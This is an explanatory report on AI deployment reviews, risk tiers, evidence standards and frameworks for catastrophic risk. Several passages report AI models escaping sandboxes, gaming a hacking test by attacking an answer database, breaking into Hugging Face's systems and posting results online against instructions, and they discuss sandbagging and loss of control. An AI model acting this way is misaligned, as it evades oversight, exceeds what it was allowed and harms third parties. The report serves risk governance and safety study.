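# How AI deployment reviews separate risks backed by evidence from speculative ones

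## What a deployment review decides and how risk tiers work

In a deployment review, an AI company decides whether its staff or outside customers may use a new model, and under what conditions. The companies that build the most capable systems, called frontier models, hold these reviews because the abilities that make a model useful in programming or biology could also help someone attack a network or build a weapon. Some of the risks reviewers consider are supported by test results or past incidents, while others rest only on an argument that harm is possible. In both cases, reviewers have to decide before anyone has much experience using the model.

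Deployment reviews can go wrong in two ways. A needless block is a restriction over a risk that was absent or too small to justify it. A missed hazard is an approval of a model that carried a serious risk. Both do harm. A company that withholds a model skilled at finding security flaws also withholds it from the people who repair them, and OpenAI argues in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Milder restrictions have drawbacks too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's newest monitoring at roughly 20%. The same article shows the harm the opposite error can do. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI was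 not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The three stages

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

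During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, computing environments with restricted outside access. The company reasons that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's disposition to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm, so it uses containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Containment has already failed once since the July incident. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that on September 20 an agent in training exploited a misconfigured name-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built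 a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work outside the sandbox. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehavior. According to 日本時事新聞, some tests look for a specific failure, such as bypassing a security restriction, while others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the classifiers it uses for the public, which automatically filter requests and answers for cyber and biological misuse.

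External deployment adds users whom OpenAI does not know, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. The company therefore runs further evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results. Outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts that monitors raised while staff were using the model, so internal use provides evidence for the decision about external deployment.

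The events of July 2026 largely explain why even a model that only employees can use should need a review. On July 16, Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its infrastructure (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models were cheating on a test of hacking ability and targeted a database that held the answers. The public had no access to these models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the case to a new airplane that falls out of the sky on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers.

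OpenAI did not disclose until July that another unreleased model, trained to work on long tasks, had caused trouble earlier in the year. The company had given a limited number of staff access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this use exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access and built new tests from what it learned. According to Transformer, in one of these failures the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI later restored staff access to the improved system. Limited internal use gave reviewers evidence that no earlier test had produced, but only by letting the failures happen.

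A model can contribute to harm without escaping. A malicious employee or an intruder could exploit the unguarded versions that researchers keep for testing. Models also write much of the code that their developers use to build and test later models. A faulty model, or a misaligned one (one that pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users would reject), could therefore skew experiments in small ways that are hard to notice. According to Transformer, industry insiders worry most about such skewed experiments.

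The law leaves nearly all of this to the companies. Of three American state laws on the subject, only California's SB 53 was in force when Transformer wrote in July. It requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to report to a state office, normally every three months. The reports are private, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe.

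### One model's path through OpenAI's process

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the fullest public account of how such a decision is made. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company routinely tests for abilities in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category.

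For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model that specifies who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and using which of the model's abilities. In cybersecurity, for example, a criminal group of modest skill might use the model to attack a reasonably well-defended company, with the model carrying out the whole attack. OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it treats a model as raising the risk of severe harm. In this example, the threshold would be the ability to automate such attacks from start to finish.

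Suppose OpenAI plans to sell access to a new model that looks unusually good at this. The framework applies to the model, as it does to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and changes in how customers can use an older model, such as permission to retrain it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides doubtful cases.

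The model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each measures a stand-in for the dangerous ability and has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then do one of three things:

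- conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend that the company put the matching safeguards in place and assess them;
- conclude that it has not, and recommend no further action;
- ask for more research, a "deep dive", which may mean attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organization.

The group makes this judgment by weighing all the available evidence, including the scores and how sound the tests were. It may decide against a restriction despite a high score if the test was poor, or continue to examine a risk despite a low score.

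If our imaginary model has crossed the threshold, the review moves from what the model can do to what would happen if people used it. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. OpenAI may guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse and blocking it, or restricting access to customers it trusts. It may guard against a misaligned model by limiting the model's permissions or having a second AI system supervise its actions. The Safeguards Report lists the ways this deployment could cause severe harm, matches each to its safeguards, and gives the evidence that the safeguards work. It also estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

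The Safety Advisory Group reads this second report alongside the first and considers how much risk comparable models from other companies already create. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it recommends deployment. If it is unsure, it can request further tests of the safeguards. If it finds them inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a different form of deployment, which for this model might mean access for vetted security professionals only. Under the framework, the group must keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which is the clearest protection in the process against needless blocks. But the decision depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently," and OpenAI attaches no number to it.

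These recommendations do not bind the company. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and it appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors oversees leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. A hazard that the advisers spotted could therefore still get through if leadership disagreed with them and the board did not step in.

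It is not entirely clear how the new stages fit into this older process. OpenAI writes in the November document that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but under the 2025 framework the group assesses every deployment in scope.

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They keep the board informed, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to elect board members. The chief executive takes part in the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares that decision, while OpenAI's safety committee advises on it.

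### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a level in a company's framework that ties a degree of capability to a required response. Companies set tiers in advance so that reviewers close to a launch date do not have to argue from scratch about how to respond to a worrying result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that companies' policies share features including conditions for halting development and a commitment to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

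OpenAI has two risk tiers. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Earlier versions of OpenAI's framework also had "low" and "medium" tiers, which the company dropped because it did not use them in practice. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for particular dangers. All three companies revise the documents that define these levels, so the table gives the date of the version it describes.

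| Framework | Threshold | Required response | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm; in biology, gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Security controls during development; adequate safeguards before deployment | In part, depending on the category |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Opens a new kind of route to severe harm; in biology, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | Safeguards during development; a halt until the company has specified them | Yes, whatever the release plans |
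| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Varies by danger; one example is significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards against misuse and theft; regular Risk Reports on threats, safeguards and remaining risk | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and other areas | Security measures; a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a use is safe enough) before release | In part: large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research |

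The last column contains some odd differences. At OpenAI's High tier, a model with dangerous cyber abilities needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model with dangerous biological abilities needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, presumably because OpenAI expects the threat to come from terrorists outside the company. For self-improvement, the High tier requires only security controls, even though developers do AI research mostly in-house. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports Anthropic's broader view that risk management starts in training and extends to internal use, and that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the danger.

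A model's tier reflects what it is able to do, not whether it has caused harm or is likely to once safeguards are in place. A model at the High tier can therefore go on sale if its residual risk is low enough. Still, a threshold that is too low puts expensive safeguards on harmless models, and one that is too high lets a dangerous model pass without a second report.

### Whether the 2025 framework still applies

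OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reports that the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. As of early December, there is no sign that OpenAI has published the replacement. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues, and said that a framework to codify such practices was still in preparation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union,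 and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation.

The April 2025 text therefore remains the public rulebook, supplemented by the stages and monitoring rules in later posts. It does not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

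## What "real" and "theoretical" mean when said of a risk

Calling a risk "theoretical" can end a discussion in a deployment review, yet the word has at least four meanings. It may mean that the harm has never happened, that it is improbable, that nobody can measure it yet, or that nobody has described how the model would cause it. Only the last is a good reason to set a risk aside. Each of the others leaves reviewers with different work to do.

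### Four meanings of "theoretical"

Some writers call a risk theoretical because the harm has never happened. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, separates observable AI risks, such as job losses and biased outputs, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. The latter count as speculative mainly because nobody has observed them, and El Louadi argues that sixty years without a catastrophe should make people more skeptical that one is coming. That inference works when the harm had a fair chance to occur. If a million people use a model for a year without a certain failure, the failure is probably rare. But for most of those sixty years no machine was capable of the feared behavior, so its absence is weak evidence about machines that might be capable of it.

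Such a record can also go out of date. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that there was no sign of autonomous agency in AI, and less than eight months later OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The two levels also overlap, since El Louadi counts job losses as observable partly because of an estimate that 300 million jobs are "at risk", which is a forecast. When a harm has no precedent, reviewers should ask whether earlier models had both the ability and the opportunity to cause it, and then watch for smaller versions of it in use.

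When someone calls a harm improbable, reviewers can ask what the probability is and where the estimate comes from, then weigh it against how bad the harm would be. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of only $100,000, although most people would find that risk easier to take seriously. A low probability lowers a risk's priority, sometimes to almost nothing, but reviewers can't tell how far without calculating the expected loss.

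Sometimes nobody can estimate a risk's probability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Their objection to invented numbers is reasonable, but missing data doesn't make the probability low. The sensible response is to look for a measurable proxy for the danger and to begin with limited use.

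As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, the investor Marc Andreessen says claims that AI will destroy humanity offer no testable hypothesis and are therefore closer to religion than to science. This argument doesn't distinguish claims that nobody has tested from claims that no result could count against. Claims that are merely untested need a test. Andreessen's criticism is fair for the untestable ones, which usually also fail to specify how the harm would come about.

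Reviewers can justifiably set a risk aside when no one has explained how the harm would happen. If someone warns that a powerful new model could be catastrophic but cannot explain who would do what with it, using which of its abilities, reviewers have nothing to test and no way to choose a safeguard. The warning also applies equally to every model, including those already on sale, so it gives no reason to block this one. Setting the risk aside does not disprove it, so reviewers should reconsider it if someone later supplies the missing steps.

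The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 contributing experts, warns of "unknown unknowns" that nobody is yet considering. OpenAI encountered some unforeseen dangers when its staff used its long-task model. Limiting access and observing the model closely helped, and a company can do both with any new model without naming a danger. To restrict a particular ability, though, it needs a reason to think that ability matters.

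European judges have made a similar distinction. In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission to use four antibiotics in animal feed, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, challenged the decision (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The danger from Pfizer's drug was theoretical in more than one way. The Danish laboratory that raised the alarm conceded that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee thought a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance spread from livestock. But a path by which resistance could reach people had been described, and the EU institutions could cite three studies that supported it.

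The court found no manifest error in the ban. It held that authorities do not have to prove a risk or wait for the harm, but may not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". According to a summary in Times Higher Education, they may act only on a "real risk", and the court's concept of risk requires some probability of harm. A risk can therefore be real in this sense before it has harmed anyone. The court wanted scientific support as well as a plausible account of how the harm could happen, which is reasonable for a ban, though the account alone is enough to keep a risk under review.

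### Hazard, risk and confidence

Part of the confusion comes from using "risk" for anything dangerous. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) favor much the same definition, which they take from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. They contrast it with ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, good or bad. Under that broader definition, an uncertain launch date is a risk, so reviewers should specify when they use "risk" to mean possible harm to people.

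A model that can break into well-defended networks is a hazard wherever it runs. How much risk it creates depends on who can use it, what it can reach and how well monitoring works. The same model might pose little risk inside a sealed sandbox and a great deal if anonymous customers could buy access. OpenAI's two reports roughly follow this division between hazard and risk, so a reviewer who declares the risk real after reading only the Capabilities Report has so far established only a hazard.

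Reviewers can also easily confuse a probability with confidence in that probability. Suppose two reviewers each put the chance of some failure at 1%. The first has watched the model fail 100 times in 10,000 trials, which places the rate under those conditions between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The second has no data and would not be surprised if the rate were 0.01% or 20%. Another thousand trials would barely change the first reviewer's estimate but might change the second's a lot, so the second reviewer has much more to gain from further testing.

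In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Their grades run from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible", with "speculative" for very weak or conflicting evidence. Each grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. For example, they call autonomous replication speculative because the two available studies point in opposite directions, which doesn't mean it is improbable. They treat weak evidence as a reason to collect more evidence rather than to dismiss a risk.

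Drug regulators avoid the problem by using separate terms. For drug safety monitoring, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines an identified risk as one with adequate evidence linking it to the medicine. A potential risk is one that there is some reason to suspect, perhaps because other drugs of the same class cause it, but that has not been confirmed. Missing information is a gap in knowledge that could matter to patients. The agency counts missing information as a safety concern, along with any identified or potential risk important enough to affect public health or the medicine's balance of benefit and risk. An AI reviewer who said "potential risk" or "missing information" instead of "theoretical" would tell colleagues more about the evidence.

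### A ladder of evidence

Reviewers can be more precise by stating how strong the evidence for a risk is. The scale below runs from weakest to strongest. The ordering is this report's own, not an official standard.

| Rung | What someone has shown | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable outcome | The harm is imaginable | How a model would bring it about |
| Described causal path | Who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, using which ability | Whether the model has the ability |
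| Ability in an artificial test | The model performs a key step under simplified conditions | Whether it could do so against real obstacles |
| Ability under realistic conditions | The model succeeds with realistic tools, targets and defenses | Whether the model or its users would do this outside a test |
| Behavior in use | The model or its users have done it outside a test | Whether it leads to serious damage |
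| Harm done | Someone has suffered a loss to which the model contributed | How often it will recur, and whether new safeguards would stop it |

Reviewers can set aside a risk that is only a conceivable outcome, but they need to address it once someone has described how it could happen. Evidence does not always develop in that order, since people sometimes discover a failure in use that nobody had thought to describe. Evidence about one model also does not automatically apply to the next, which may be more capable or have better safeguards.

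The closest published match comes from cybersecurity. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity level for each technique, based on evidence of its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalog by maturity to prioritize between emerging and mature threats. MITRE's levels correspond to the artificial-test, realistic-conditions and behavior-in-use rungs, but none covers a threat that rests only on an argument. That suits a catalog of known techniques, but a deployment review also has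 to consider things that nobody has yet made a model do.

Uuk and colleagues graded the quality of studies rather than the kind of event observed. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They classed a study as speculative if it received even one mark of "insufficient". They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible and gave none a "highly" grade in either direction. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

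This approach accounts for the quality of a test and for evidence that a risk is absent, which the ladder does not. A sloppy test under realistic conditions ranks higher on the ladder than a careful test under artificial ones. Reviewers who use the ladder should therefore note test quality and any contrary results next to the rung. The ladder does preserve some information that this approach can lose. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a study that finds dangerous behavior in a somewhat artificial setting can receive the same "speculative" label as one that finds nothing.

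Other published schemes are coarser or serve a different purpose. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven kinds, including tests, expert judgment and formal methods, without ranking them by strength. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses two categories from an earlier edition of the international report. Evidence of harm is "clear and established" for scams, bias and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Such labels need a date because the evidence changes. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that criminal groups and state-associated attackers used AI in their operations.

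People sometimes disagree even about the supposedly clear cases. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center, who considered AI discrimination a problem "that really doesn't exist". A reviewer who states the level of evidence for a risk at least has to point to the test or incident that supports that rating, which a colleague can then check.

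### Three hypothetical risks

Imagine that a company is reviewing a new model for programming and scientific research, with three risks on the agenda.

The first risk is lost files. An earlier version of the model deleted several customers' work, and the new one shares most of its design. At least for the earlier version, this risk has reached "harm done", the top of the ladder. The damage was modest because most customers had backups.

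The company also worries that a criminal group with modest skills could use the model to attack a reasonably well-defended business. Testers built a copy of a corporate network with working defenses, and the model completed the attack without help, which is evidence of its ability under realistic conditions. Nobody has seen criminals use the model this way, but they could not have done so before its release.

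Finally, biologists have described the steps by which an expert might use the model to develop a pathogen more dangerous than any known, and the abilities each step would require. Nobody has tested whether the model has those abilities. Such a pathogen could kill millions, but the only evidence so far is a described causal path. If the biologists had said only that AI might one day cause a plague, that would have been a conceivable outcome, and the reviewers could have set it aside.

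The lost files rank first by evidence and the pathogen last, but ranking by severity reverses the order. The ladder therefore cannot set priorities by itself, but it helps reviewers choose what to do next. They can have engineers fix the deletion fault, and assess safeguards and access limits against the network attack. For the pathogen, they need to test, with harmless substitutes, whether the model can perform the component steps.

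Severe risks will often sit low on the ladder for reasons unrelated to how likely they are. No responsible laboratory would make the pathogen to complete the test. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that realistic evidence of the most dangerous properties they studied may be impossible to obtain responsibly, and they advise regulators not to hold every kind of risk to the same standard of evidence. This advice could be abused, because anyone with a frightening story could claim that proof is impossible to get. A fair check is to ask for evidence about the individual steps, which testers can often examine safely even when they cannot test the whole chain.

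### The evidence dilemma

If reviewers wait for stronger evidence, they become surer of their decision, but the harm may arrive first. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures and entrench them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

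Evidence about AI risks lags behind the technology for several reasons. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens in the real world, and models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested. Developers also keep much of what they know private. Bengio and colleagues add that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

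They wrote for policymakers, but a company's reviewers face the same choice with less time to make it. Restricting a model whenever someone describes a path to harm will lead to many needless blocks, while waiting to see the behavior in use will let hazards through. A company has some advantages over a government, since it can run its own tests and quickly change access to its model. But it also has a commercial reason to wait for more evidence before restricting anything, because a delayed release can lose customers to a less cautious rival.

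Developers have options between blocking a model and releasing it without added safeguards. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. They acted on an unresolved possibility, before any attack. It is hard to know whether they judged the risk correctly, because if no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one or there may have been none to prevent.

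Careful assessment can add to the delay. Uuk and colleagues published their grading in October 2026, but they stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and covered models available up to the middle of that year. Reviewers who relied on that grading alone would judge a new model by evidence about models more than a year older.

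## Criteria for putting a risk on the list

No company can test every new model for every danger that someone has described, so each keeps a list of risks to check routinely. A listed risk has a capability threshold, tests and a required response, while reviewers might consider an unlisted risk only if someone raises it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a capability that presents a "real risk of severe harm" can go on either of two lists. Tracked Categories are the areas OpenAI tests routinely. Research Categories are areas that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria for tracking. OpenAI studies these and may later move them to the tracked list.

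### The five criteria

To be *plausible*, a risk needs an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. This is the "described causal path" on the ladder of evidence, and it excludes warnings that name a disaster without explaining how it would happen. OpenAI does not ask how probable the pathway is. The criterion is hard to apply to AI self-improvement. OpenAI can describe the start of the pathway, where models take over the work of AI researchers and new capabilities arrive faster than the company's oversight can handle. But it calls the consequences "hard-to-predict", so the step from rapid progress to severe harm is missing. OpenAI tracks the risk anyway, which is defensible because the described part of the pathway ends with the company unable to spot new dangers, and by then it would be too late to work out the rest.

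A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A high score on a biology quiz, for example, is weak evidence that a model could help a beginner get a laboratory procedure to work. The criterion excludes risks that can only be tested with such loose proxies, as well as risks that a company cannot legally study. Sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use, is especially hard to measure. Testers can instruct a model to underperform and see whether it can do so without being detected. It is much harder to find out whether the model does this unprompted, since a successful attempt would look like an ordinary low score. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a Research Category.

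The *severe* criterion requires a plausible threat model that leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This excludes most of the harms that users report, such as biased answers and individual scams, which OpenAI handles through other safety work. Large-scale fraud is harder to classify because OpenAI does not specify whether losses from many separate incidents add up. If each victim lost $20,000, for example, it would take ten million victims to reach $200 billion. Meta's equivalent document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists automated fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, but its standard is "significant financial loss", with no dollar figure.

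*Net new* means that people could not bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, for example with the tools and resources available in 2021. OpenAI counts the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost as parts of the outcome. The criterion excludes help that a search engine or a textbook could have given just as well. Ransomware is hard to classify because criminals were breaking into companies and demanding money long before 2021. Suppose three people could once attack two companies a month, and a model lets them attack 200 for the same money. The outcome is old if the threat model describes it as "extortion of a company", but new if the description is three people extorting 200 companies a month. Reviewers could get either answer by choosing the description, so they should settle on one before they see any test results.

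The last criterion is that the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that either people feel it at once or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy. This excludes harms that develop slowly enough for society to correct them. Job losses that build up over a decade would probably not qualify, since governments would have time to respond. Meta describes a harder case, in which people let AI systems supervise more and more work, lose the skill to do it themselves, and eventually cannot step in when a system malfunctions. Someone could reverse that decline at almost every point before the end, when it becomes irreversible. OpenAI's definition applies to the harm "once realized", which suggests judging such a case by its end rather than its slow start.

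A risk that fails any one criterion stays off the main list, however well it meets the others. For example, a danger that could kill millions is left off if nobody can test for it.

### Meta, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic

OpenAI credits Meta with part of the idea. Meta (2025) issued version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* on February 3, 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI published its criteria. Meta has since rewritten and renamed the document and added loss of control to the risks it covers. According to Fortune (2026), Meta evaluated Muse Spark under the updated framework before launching the model in April.

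Meta's current version has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It has no separate criterion for measurability. Instead, Meta counts a risk as plausible only if it can identify a causal pathway and define at least one "simulatable" scenario along it. A risk that nobody knows how to simulate is therefore rejected as implausible, even though the problem is with the available tests. OpenAI's separate criterion for measurability is better because it records whether a risk lacks plausibility or measurability.

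Meta relaxes its own rule for loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and having no feasible way to regain that ability. It considers many of the resulting harms unforeseeable, so it does not try to list them. Instead, it looks for the failure of two controls, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. OpenAI also assumes the end of the causal path for self-improvement. Both companies accept an incomplete path when the danger would leave them unable to see or stop what came next.

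Meta groups dangers whose tests are too immature as "emerging" outcomes, a category that resembles OpenAI's Research Categories. One is physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones to injure people. Meta suggests starting with an easy task in simulation, such as flying a drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If the model cannot do even that, reviewers may be able to rule out the larger danger well before anyone has a test that could confirm it.

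The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) identifies four features of the risks that most need special treatment:

- the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow;
- the harm could be severe and large in scale;
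- there is a credible pathway to it;
- it could happen too fast to stop, or be impossible to reverse.

These criteria overlap heavily with OpenAI's but don't include measurability. The Forum also states that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that the potential for catastrophe can justify including improbable scenarios. It reports an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behavior. The Forum says there is no established way to assess advanced autonomous behavior, so companies could not have reached this consensus if they had all required a good test first.

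Anthropic can put much of a threat model into a single threshold. Its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, specifies the attacker, the harm and what the model would contribute. This lets Anthropic fit each threshold to its danger. But a threshold alone doesn't explain why a company chose that danger over another. When a company has general criteria, as OpenAI does, outsiders can check its choices against them.

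### The legal tests

Regulation partly determines which risks companies list. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to have a framework for catastrophic risk. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the two in one definition, which covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These figures follow California's law, while the framework's four risk areas follow the European code: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

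| Scheme | How bad the harm must be | Must it be new? | Must it be testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tracked Categories | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, compared with tools such as those of 2021 | Yes |
| Meta | Large-scale and devastating; no figure | Yes, compared with existing tools other than general-purpose AI | Yes, as part of plausibility |
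| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | Yes, the model must add to the risk | No |
| California and EU rules, as summarized by OpenAI | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | No separate test; the model must contribute materially | No |

The legal standard is much lower than OpenAI's. If a model helped someone attack a water system, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion in damage, the harm would exceed both of California's figures but fall well short of severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would probably still be testing for the ability, because a larger attack of the same kind would qualify. The gap matters more for dangers that could kill hundreds of people but not thousands, because they could be catastrophic under the law and never become a Tracked Category.

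The requirement that the losses come from a single incident could exclude some very large losses. A fraud that took $20,000 from each of ten million people would total 200 times the legal figure, but it would meet the requirement only if a court treated the whole operation as one incident.

The rules are narrower for internal deployment. SB 53's reporting duty covers internal use, but OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its legal framework to internal models only in some cases, and those assessments cover only risks from a model circumventing oversight. That would include a model disabling its monitors while staff used it, but apparently not an employee using an unreleased model to plan a biological attack, although the harm could be far greater. OpenAI does not distinguish California's requirements here from those of the European code. Meta promises more broadly to assess catastrophic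 risk from internal use regularly and, where appropriate, to send the authorities a summary. It expects to rely mainly on monitoring and on tests designed around internal threats.

Loss of control has also become a legal issue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

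### What OpenAI moved in 2025

When OpenAI introduced its five criteria in April 2025, it applied them to its existing categories. Cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons stayed on the main list, the Tracked Categories. OpenAI divided an older category, Model Autonomy, into three parts and kept only self-improvement on that list. The other two parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became Research Categories, as did nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

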